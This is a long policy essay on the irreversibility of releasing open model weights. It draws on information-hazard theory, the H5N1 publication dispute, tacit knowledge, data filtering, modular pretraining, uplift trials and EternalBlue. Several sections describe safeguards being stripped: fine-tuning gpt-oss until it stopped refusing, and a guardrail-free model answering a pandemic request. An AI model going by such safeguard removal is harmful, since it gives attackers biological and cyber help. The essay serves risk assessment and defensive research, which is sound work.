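American export law treats posted weights much like a posted article. The comparison is fair in one way, since a developer can't recall weights any more than a journal can recall an article. But an article is permanent mainly because people have read it and can pass on what they learned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb, said in 1947 that physicists had known sin and that "this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". It is less clear that people gain that kind of lasting knowledge from a file of numbers.

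### Kinds of dangerous information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) surveys the ways true information can do harm, and quotes Oppenheimer. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by how the information spreads.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, and sometimes learning that something is possible is enough for a capable team to start working on it. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search.

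Some of these hazards last longer than others. A blueprint stays exact however often people copy it, and an idea may be short enough to remember after one hearing. Attention usually fades, although a clumsy attempt at suppression can revive it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom has a separate category for information systems that work as designed but serve a harmful purpose. He was thinking of government databases and search companies' records, but a released model fits the description well. His scheme therefore classifies a model separately from the statements it produces, and only the statements count as released facts.

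### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The best-documented argument about whether to publish dangerous biological facts began in 2011, when two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers before publication.

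In December the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says the board had no legal authority over publication, so the recommendation was not binding. Still, *Nature*'s editor called the recommendation unprecedented, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

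Board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the possible harm of full publication outweighed its benefits. They also believed society could get most of the benefit by learning that the danger existed, without learning how to produce it. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted to publish the idea but withhold the data.

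That plan required a way to give the missing details to people who monitor flu outbreaks. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, who read the full and shortened papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction wouldn't work in this case because nobody had a practical system for sending the details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the teams had not used new methods.

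The board met again at the end of March, with revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. They expected the data to help with surveillance, and feared that withholding it would damage the international cooperation on which flu preparedness depends. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper still gave direct and immediate help to anyone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to use the findings.

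The government accepted the recommendation in April, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June and made it free to read, the blog emptywheel (2012) reported.

For facts, then, the asymmetry behind the one-way-bet argument is real. The board reversed its December advice to withhold after a few months, but nobody could have reversed the June publication. The secrecy was never complete, however, because Fouchier had already presented the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount this in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* and warn that late attempts at secrecy can draw attention to the information officials want to hide.

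The case also shows a limit of the comparison with weights. The board could read each paper from beginning to end and mark the passages it wanted removed. Nobody can review a model that way, because what someone could learn from it about a subject depends on billions of numbers taken together and on questions that nobody has asked yet.

### Knowledge that comes from practice

Both sides in the bird flu dispute mostly assumed that a competent reader could repeat the experiments from the printed page. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) argue that the board should have examined this assumption first. Scientific papers rarely describe the failures that came before a result. One team they studied spent two years on a step that its published article covers in two sentences. When a colleague sat beside that team's expert and used the same materials, the expert got 2,000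 successful results and the colleague got 20. Yet the board had interviewed the flu papers' lead authors and not the people who did the laboratory work.

The classic statement of this point is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which distinguishes explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes both definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people mostly have to learn it from each other or by practice. Riding a bicycle is the usual example.

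Mackenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from history. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, they recall that Manhattan Project physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the nuclear material, but the Los Alamos laboratory needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on it.

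From this they conclude that the world could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear physics textbooks will survive anything short of social collapse. But if the last experienced designers die without training successors, their skills will be lost, and a later government would have to go through something like the original process of invention. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

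The main reply is that reinventing something is easier than inventing it. The second team knows that it can be done, has the textbooks, and may be able to buy equipment that the first team had to build. It may also settle for a cruder result. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of this. They say their findings don't rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts, and that part of the Soviet delay came from the effort of producing plutonium in a country ruined by war. They still claim that reinvention would be much harder than people assume, and the Soviet and British cases support this.

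The argument applies less well to biology. Only weapons laboratories practise nuclear weapons design, so closing them could stop the skill from being passed on. Universities, hospitals and drug companies teach ordinary laboratory skills and will continue to do so. The WHO participants observed that the methods in the bird flu papers were already widely used in biomedical research. Some skills do belong only to weapons programmes and could plausibly disappear. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that Soviet and American programmes struggled for years to turn laboratory results into weapons.

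### What a coaching model might preserve

A model that answers questions could prevent some of the loss that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. For example, a potter might try to revive a glaze from a manual printed in 1920. The manual gives the recipe, but the glaze keeps cracking, and everyone who knew why has died. Unlike the manual, a model trained on thousands of potters' discussions can respond to the potter's particular failure. It might ask how quickly the kiln cools and suggest cooling it more slowly.

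Some tacit knowledge could be written down but was left out of the official write-up. People may have recorded it in theses, equipment manuals or online complaints about failed experiments, where a beginner is unlikely to find it. A model can gather this material and apply it to the problem a person describes. AI systems do very well on questions about virology procedures, which suggests that people can put a good deal of troubleshooting into words.

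Other knowledge is physical skill. The potter still has to learn by practice how thickly to apply the glaze, and a model can at most shorten that practice by commenting on the results. It also can't pass on judgement that nobody recorded and that it can't infer. When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers, the designers had put much of their understanding into computer programs, some with a million lines of code, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Today's models are far more flexible than those programs, but only trials with people doing the physical work can show how far they make up for missing skill and judgement.

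Publishing a model's weights makes any coaching the model can give lasting. Teachers retire and companies eventually shut down old services, but a beginner can still get answers from a saved copy of the weights decades later. This weakens the claim that hard-won knowledge fades when practitioners stop passing it on. The worry here is the permanence of the tool rather than of the facts, since the same facts printed on paper would not provide coaching.

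### Which facts a release adds

Most of the facts in a language model were public before its release, because developers train models largely on published web pages, books and papers. Those sources would still exist if every copy of the weights disappeared. Lewis and colleagues propose that information is highly hazardous only if it significantly increases someone's capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. By that standard, most of the facts a model can recite add little in themselves, even if the model makes them easier to find.

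There are two exceptions. One is a conclusion drawn from scattered facts. A journalist might work out that two companies have an unannounced plan to merge from public records of a property lease, a job advertisement and a private jet's flights. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle, in which a piece is less hazardous when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to find matters most. A model trained on millions of documents can combine pieces that no single reader has seen together. It can also indicate which pieces are important, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

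Once someone posts the assembled answer, it is a released fact like any other. A user of a closed model can also post its answers, and human experts do the same work when they write review articles. But when the weights are published, no developer can refuse a request to assemble the answer.

The other exception is a new result, meaning a finding that a model can help produce but that appears nowhere in its training data, such as the answer to an open scientific question. The finding doesn't exist yet when the weights are released, so no committee could review it the way the NSABB reviewed the flu papers. It becomes a released fact only when someone generates it and makes it public. Until then, the release has made only the means of producing it permanent.

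How much a new result matters depends partly on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues reason that publishing an easy result gives little to a few sophisticated attackers, who would probably discover it themselves. It gives more to a large number of unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never have discovered it alone. The same reasoning applies to details that scientists have deliberately left out of papers. The WHO participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could fill such gaps. If a model can fill them too, past redactions protect less than they used to.

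### Training a model without the dangerous facts

A developer can't delete a sentence from a finished model. The closest it can come to redaction is removing documents from the training data before training the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One was trained on the full dataset. For the others, a filter flagged documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A less strict version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and restore those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation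 used for training.

To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

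O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid a leading alternative safeguard.

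O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They suggest that the real obstacle may be getting good training text. The dataset and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. They say nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the result.

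Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and use facts that filtering had removed from their memory. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, blocked these answers. But none of the defences the researchers tested held up when further training was combined with supplied text.

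O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. This is persuasive when the passage plainly states the answer, as it did in their test, but less so when a beginner needs the passage explained or has to combine twenty of them. A filtered model could still do some of that explaining and combining.

So developers can remove many facts from a model without removing its general abilities, at least at this size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a stronger model might infer some missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains. O'Brien and colleagues tested only factual knowledge, in models that were weak even for their size, and they call for experiments at larger scales.

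Several large developers have said that they filter their training data, but when *Deep Ignorance* was published, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Three months later, a review, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), found filtering promising. Filtering appears to work better against complex activities such as assisting with weapons than against simple behaviours such as producing offensive text. One likely reason, offered by O'Brien and colleagues, is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while producing offensive text requires no particular knowledge.

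Bengio and colleagues also note that datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have found all the harmful material, and that removing it can make a model less useful for legitimate work. A company with a closed model could reduce that loss of usefulness by training the model without the sensitive material and then, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users. If the weights are published, anyone who obtains the database can connect it to the model.

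### How permanent released facts are

Nobody can take back a fact that many people have read. Withdrawing it may be possible for a short time, if only a journal and a few reviewers have copies, but even the flu results had reached a conference audience before the board saw them. Keeping a fact takes almost no effort, so withdrawing it doesn't get easier with time.

A fact can become less dangerous while remaining true, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue would happen if nobody kept the skills needed to use it. Facts can also become more dangerous, and Lewis and colleagues point out that this happens when a technique they depend on gets cheaper. A model that coaches beginners could likewise increase the danger of facts printed decades earlier.

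Publishing a dangerous fact often helps people offset it, because defenders can read it as well as attackers. In 2001 Australian researchers published an unexpected result about an animal virus, which alarmed biosecurity experts. Some experts later said the paper had been useful, because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Withholding a fact can delay this kind of response. In 2013 researchers held back the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new toxin because, they said, no antitoxin worked against it. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted the original findings. Physical controls can also offset a released fact, if they stop readers from getting the materials needed to act on it.

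Most facts in a released model were already public. Whether the rest would have become public anyway depends on how soon someone else would have discovered them. The two flu teams reached the same general conclusion at about the same time through different experiments, so silence from one of them would not have kept it secret for long. A government can sometimes estimate this for a finished paper by asking who else is working on the problem, but it can't do so for results that people will generate with a model years after its release, because nobody can say at release what those results will be.

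## The released model as a reusable tool

Unlike a printed manual, a model can answer a potter's follow-up questions about a cracked glaze and fit its advice to the potter's kiln.

A pottery manual will have the same pages in ten years. A saved copy of a model's weights won't change by itself either, but its holder can train the model on ten more years of potters' discussions, or connect it to a camera so that it can inspect pots.

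### Gains after release

Reviewers usually judge a model by what it can do when it is released. If the weights are public, this underestimates what people will eventually get from the model, because they can improve it without the developer releasing anything new.

People who download a released model can fine-tune it on training material from models that didn't exist when it was released. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how capable someone could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To improve its biology skills, they used a stronger OpenAI model, o3, to help generate the training material. Anyone improving gpt-oss in 2029 will be able to use the models of 2029 in the same way.

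Scaffolding can also add abilities to a released model without any work by its developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. By February the search company Perplexity was offering a research assistant that browsed the web, and Wallace and colleagues understood this to be R1 with browsing added.

A user can also run a model for longer, for example by having it attempt a problem fifty times and keeping the best attempt. This takes more computing time, the price of which tends to fall. Repeated attempts work best when a good answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

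Modifying a model may also take less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping people remove safeguards from specialised biological models as one way language models could increase risk.

None of this guarantees a large improvement. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions repeatedly and took its most common answer, the scores didn't rise. Extra training barely improved its hacking. The model mostly failed because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. So a lower estimate of a model's abilities can be close to the truth. But anyone with the weights can try again whenever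 a better method appears.

### Testing a model that people will modify

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a common argument for exempting open-weight models from safety reviews. The argument is that testing a model before release is pointless if anyone can strip out its safeguards, because an attacker won't use the version that passed the test. The Trump administration's voluntary review apparently exempts these models. MacCarthy cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who told a Chinese model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked for help. The model answered, though this doesn't show whether the answer would have worked.

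MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He's right that safeguards are worth having, but his argument doesn't show that testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals much about what an attacker could do.

Testers should modify an open-weight model before evaluating it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this "a crucial step" for open-weight releases in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) agree in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their support is somewhat more persuasive because Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models, co-wrote the framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI. It recommends that developers assess what a well-resourced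 actor could extract from the weights through fine-tuning. A capability that is tolerable in a closed model could therefore count as dangerous in an open one.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model by skill and resources, from ordinary users who never change the weights to teams as well equipped as the developer's own. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Testers therefore have to assume that someone skilled will modify the model, even if their main worry is amateurs.

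Removable safeguards are therefore a reason to test more thoroughly. But testers can only try the modifications they know about and have the resources to carry out. A developer needs to leave a margin between the test result and the level it considers dangerous, to allow for methods not yet invented, and it has little evidence for deciding how large that margin should be. Tse and colleagues point out that the field hasn't yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

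### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues observed that other developers had estimated the harm from recent open-weight models by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests as released. We can learn little from that refusal rate about a version that someone has trained not to refuse.

The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained it to do well on biology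 questions while using a web browser. They never published the modified weights.

For comparison, they tested three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level for biology, the point at which a model meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat.

Experts scored about 20% on a set of long written questions about biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure its knowledge. The modified version scored higher than the experts.

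The modified model, however, scored below the expert level of 54% on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

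The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It beat DeepSeek's model with browsing by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the competing models. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

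Some scepticism is reasonable, because OpenAI was testing a model that it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their scaffolding basic, so a determined attacker might do better. Scoring close to o3 was also only limited reassurance, because OpenAI's best models were already reaching the High threshold in biology that o3 had stayed under. OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025.

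Wallace and colleagues also warned that if developers compare each release only with existing open models, a series of small increases could bring open models to the High level without any single release appearing to add much risk. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk. They wrote that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. Releasing models safely would then probably require new safeguards and more investment in protecting society from biological threats.

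### Tests of open models in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological, chemical and hacking tasks. The modified versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models and provided no new uplift. An outside group, FAR.AI, tested Inkling for the same dangers before release and found nothing that would meaningfully add to the risk existing open models already pose.

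Thinking Machines describes fine-tuning its models to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology, so the Inkling result is weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve. Inkling was also compared with other open models, which had improved since August 2025. A model found to give "no new uplift" in 2026 could therefore be considerably more capable than one with the same finding in 2025. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models isn't sufficient, and says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

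Government testers have concentrated on hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, noting that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it hadn't tried to optimise them. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before Moonshot published the weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model on the hacking tasks but well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't block the testers' requests for help with attacks, so an attacker would have had little need to remove them. The assessment didn't cover biology.

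### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers can try to make a released model harder to modify, but the protection has to be in the weights, because whoever runs the model can leave out any filters that run alongside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe 16 unsolved problems in this field. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical goal is to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble for most people.

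Current methods are far from preventing people from removing a released model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues write that methods for making a model "forget" dangerous knowledge tend to hide the knowledge, so a little further training can bring it back. They also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and one with them removed widens as models get larger.

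Keeping dangerous material out of the training data still appears to be the most durable approach. But UK AISI found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that the effect does not necessarily survive fine-tuning in models trained on proteins.

Making safeguards laborious to remove also has a weakness, because only one team has to do the work. A safeguard that takes experts a month to remove stops amateurs only until some group of experts publishes a model without it. The delay could still be useful, and it might last for years if nobody with the necessary skill wants to share such a model.

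A newer approach separates dangerous knowledge from the rest of the model during training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which was developed at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. It adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the training changes the virology module more than the general weights. The developer can later delete that module, which should remove most of what the model learned about virology.

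They first tried this with children's stories, using modules for topics such as aliens. Removing a topic's module left the model performing almost exactly as if it had never trained on that topic. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on ordinary text and four sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting modules worked nearly as well as leaving the material out of training, and the model also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. When they used a common "forgetting" method instead, fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge.

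The method also saves money. To offer every combination of four subjects, a developer would have to train 16 separate models, but a single modular model can provide them all. Anthropic considers training separate versions of a frontier model prohibitively expensive. With modules, a company could give vetted laboratories the full model and publish the weights with the virology module deleted. The company would have to keep that module private, because anyone who obtained it could add it back to the published model.

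Amodei cited this research in Anthropic's July statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. It is still at an early stage. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 560 times as many, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its commercial models. On the subject the researchers had removed, larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size, which is encouraging, but they still did better than smaller models. The researchers also haven't worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions, which a useful assistant needs to do.

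### Measured uplift

Test scores measure what a model can do by itself. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the other resources they have, so measuring it requires human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants attempted tasks that together represented a demanding piece of virology work. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and limited the other 76 to the internet.

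Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The null result is evidence against a mid-2025 chatbot being able to turn most beginners into competent virologists. Smaller effects are harder to exclude because only nine people finished. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

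The results for individual tasks are weak evidence of a benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain most of the differences. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at one basic laboratory skill, compared with 63% of the other group. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons and left out everyone who dropped out.

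Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, says the results surprised many experts, who had expected a larger effect. It describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. It also found that newer models gave more accurate advice in 2026. Some beginners may have struggled because of the incorrect advice as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, which laboratory work depends on and a chatbot can't supply. If the lack of tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, better models might not change the result much.

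The 2025 result is a poor basis for deciding about models released now. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came out about a year after the trial and may well give better advice than the models the participants used. More accurate advice might still not help a beginner who can't carry it out, and only another laboratory trial can show whether it would.

AI already helps novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. In the 2026 trial *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. A biological attack would involve both computer and laboratory work, so physical controls matter more if AI makes the planning easier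 but leaves the laboratory work hard.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is a well-known example of a dangerous software tool that stayed public while its effect shrank. The US National Security Agency developed it to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after the agency warned the company that the tool had been stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and nobody could withdraw it after that.

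In May, criminals used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The patch was two months old by then, but many organisations hadn't installed it or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely updated. In June another attack, NotPetya, used EternalBlue among other methods and caused billions of dollars of damage.

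That same June, security researchers also improved the tool by adapting it to an early version of Windows 10 that the leaked tool couldn't attack. The March patch stopped the adapted tool too, because it fixed the flaw that both tools relied on.

EternalBlue is still easy to find online. It is useless against a patched computer, although attackers kept finding unpatched ones for years. So a tool that can't be withdrawn won't necessarily remain dangerous, even if people keep improving it. The patch couldn't undo the damage from 2017, and it didn't stop NotPetya from reaching some patched computers by stealing passwords from others on the same network.

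A language model is harder to defend against than EternalBlue because it can help with many tasks, not just one. If defenders close one route, a user can ask the model about another.

### What would count as a patch in biology

A biological patch would have to make an attack fail, or do much less harm, whichever model the attacker used and however much someone had improved it. Vaccines are the closest equivalent, but they are much harder to supply. Microsoft could copy its patch at almost no cost and send it to customers over the internet, while a vaccine has to be developed and tested, and every dose has to be manufactured and delivered. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow this can be. Vaccine developers also usually need to know what they are defending against, and they may not find out in advance, whereas Microsoft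 knew which flaw to fix a month before the leak.

Physical controls, such as DNA order screening, can be in place before an attack, and they don't depend on which model an attacker uses. But they need wider adoption than software patches do. A patch usually protects a hospital that installs it, even if other hospitals don't. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can still look for the one that doesn't, so screening has to be nearly universal to give similar protection.

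Other measures, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of good protective masks, and monitoring that detects outbreaks early, would help against many diseases, including new ones. They are attractive because nobody has to guess which threat a future version of the model might help create. But they are expensive and slow to install, and they limit an outbreak after an attack instead of preventing it. Tse and colleagues make resilience part of the decision to release, so the same model might be acceptable in a well-protected society but not in a poorly protected one.

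### How permanent the tool is

As with the original weights, nobody can take back the stripped or improved versions that others publish.

A released model doesn't become less effective the way EternalBlue did. Many of the computers EternalBlue could attack would eventually have been scrapped even without a patch, but human bodies aren't replaced with less vulnerable ones every few years. A model's knowledge does go out of date, and old software can become awkward to run, but a user can fix both problems by connecting the model to a search engine and updating the software around it. An old model remains just as capable after most people lose interest in it and move to better ones.

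Later measures can offset the danger, but they have to work against what the model will be able to do in several years. If a safety plan relies on a model being bad at troubleshooting, one successful round of fine-tuning could undermine it. Fine-tuning is less likely to undermine controls on materials, provided that attackers can't easily get around them. These controls also have to last as long as people keep copies of the weights.

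How much a release adds to the tools people already have depends on which other models they can get. The release of gpt-oss added little in biology, since people could already download models that were nearly as capable. A model far ahead of every other open model would add much more, at least until a competitor released one as good.

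## The minimum capability available to everyone

How much a release adds depends on the capability floor, the best that anyone with a given budget can get from public models at the time. As a formula:

*F(t, B) = the highest P(m, t, B) among all models m that are public at time t*

B is the budget, and P(m, t, B) is the best score on a chosen test that a person can get from model m by spending B, with the methods and prices of time t. A model is public if anyone can download its weights. A closed model may offer more for the same money, but it doesn't count towards the floor because its developer can withdraw it.

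The floor depends on the test and the budget. The floor for translating a contract may be very high on a budget of $20, while the floor for troubleshooting a laboratory procedure is low even with $20,000.

Suppose the best score anyone can get on a biology exam by spending $1,000 to run a released model is 75%. If a developer then releases a model that scores 60%, people can keep using the better one, so the minimum capability available to everyone stays at 75%. A release can therefore raise this minimum but can't lower it. The minimum could fall if every copy of the best model disappeared, which is very unlikely for a popular model, or if computing became so expensive that $1,000 bought much less of it.

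The floor can also rise even if all new releases stop. For example, a public model might score 90% on the exam, but only with $5,000 of computing. If the price of computing drops to a fifth, people with $1,000 can get the same score from the same model. Better fine-tuning and scaffolding have the same effect.

### Floor and ceiling

AI can make existing abilities available to many more people, and it can also let a few people do things that no one could do before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) draws this distinction for biology.

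Sandbrink expects language models mainly to raise the minimum capability available to everyone, because they would help non-experts with laboratory work and so lower the barriers to misuse. Biological design tools, which are AI models that specialists use to design things like proteins, mainly extend what the most sophisticated actors can do. Sandbrink worries more that the two will converge. A language model that could operate a design tool for a beginner might increase the greatest possible harm and put it within many people's reach.

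Most open-weight language models raise the minimum capability available to everyone more than they raise the maximum available to anyone, because the best-equipped governments and companies already have closed models that are at least as good. But a skilled group that closed developers refuse to serve may gain a lot from a slightly weaker model that it can run privately, and a new design tool might give experts something they couldn't get anywhere else.

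### What one release adds

The level of the floor is easy to confuse with the part of it that one release is responsible for. That part is a subtraction, like the one for the escaped weed:

*contribution of model A = floor with A released − floor without A released*

Suppose the floor on some test is 80. In July a developer publishes model A, which raises the floor to 100. An equally good model, B, would have appeared the following January whatever A's developer did.

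| Period | Floor with A | Floor without A | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| July to December | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| January onwards | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Releasing A raises the floor from 80 to 100, and it will never go back to 80. But withholding A would have kept the floor at 80 only until January, so the release adds 20 points for six months and nothing afterwards.

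The result depends heavily on B. If B scored 90 instead of 100, A would add 20 points for six months and then 10 points until some other model reached 100. If no equal model would ever have appeared, A would add 20 points permanently. And if somebody used A to do serious damage in October, that damage would remain after January.

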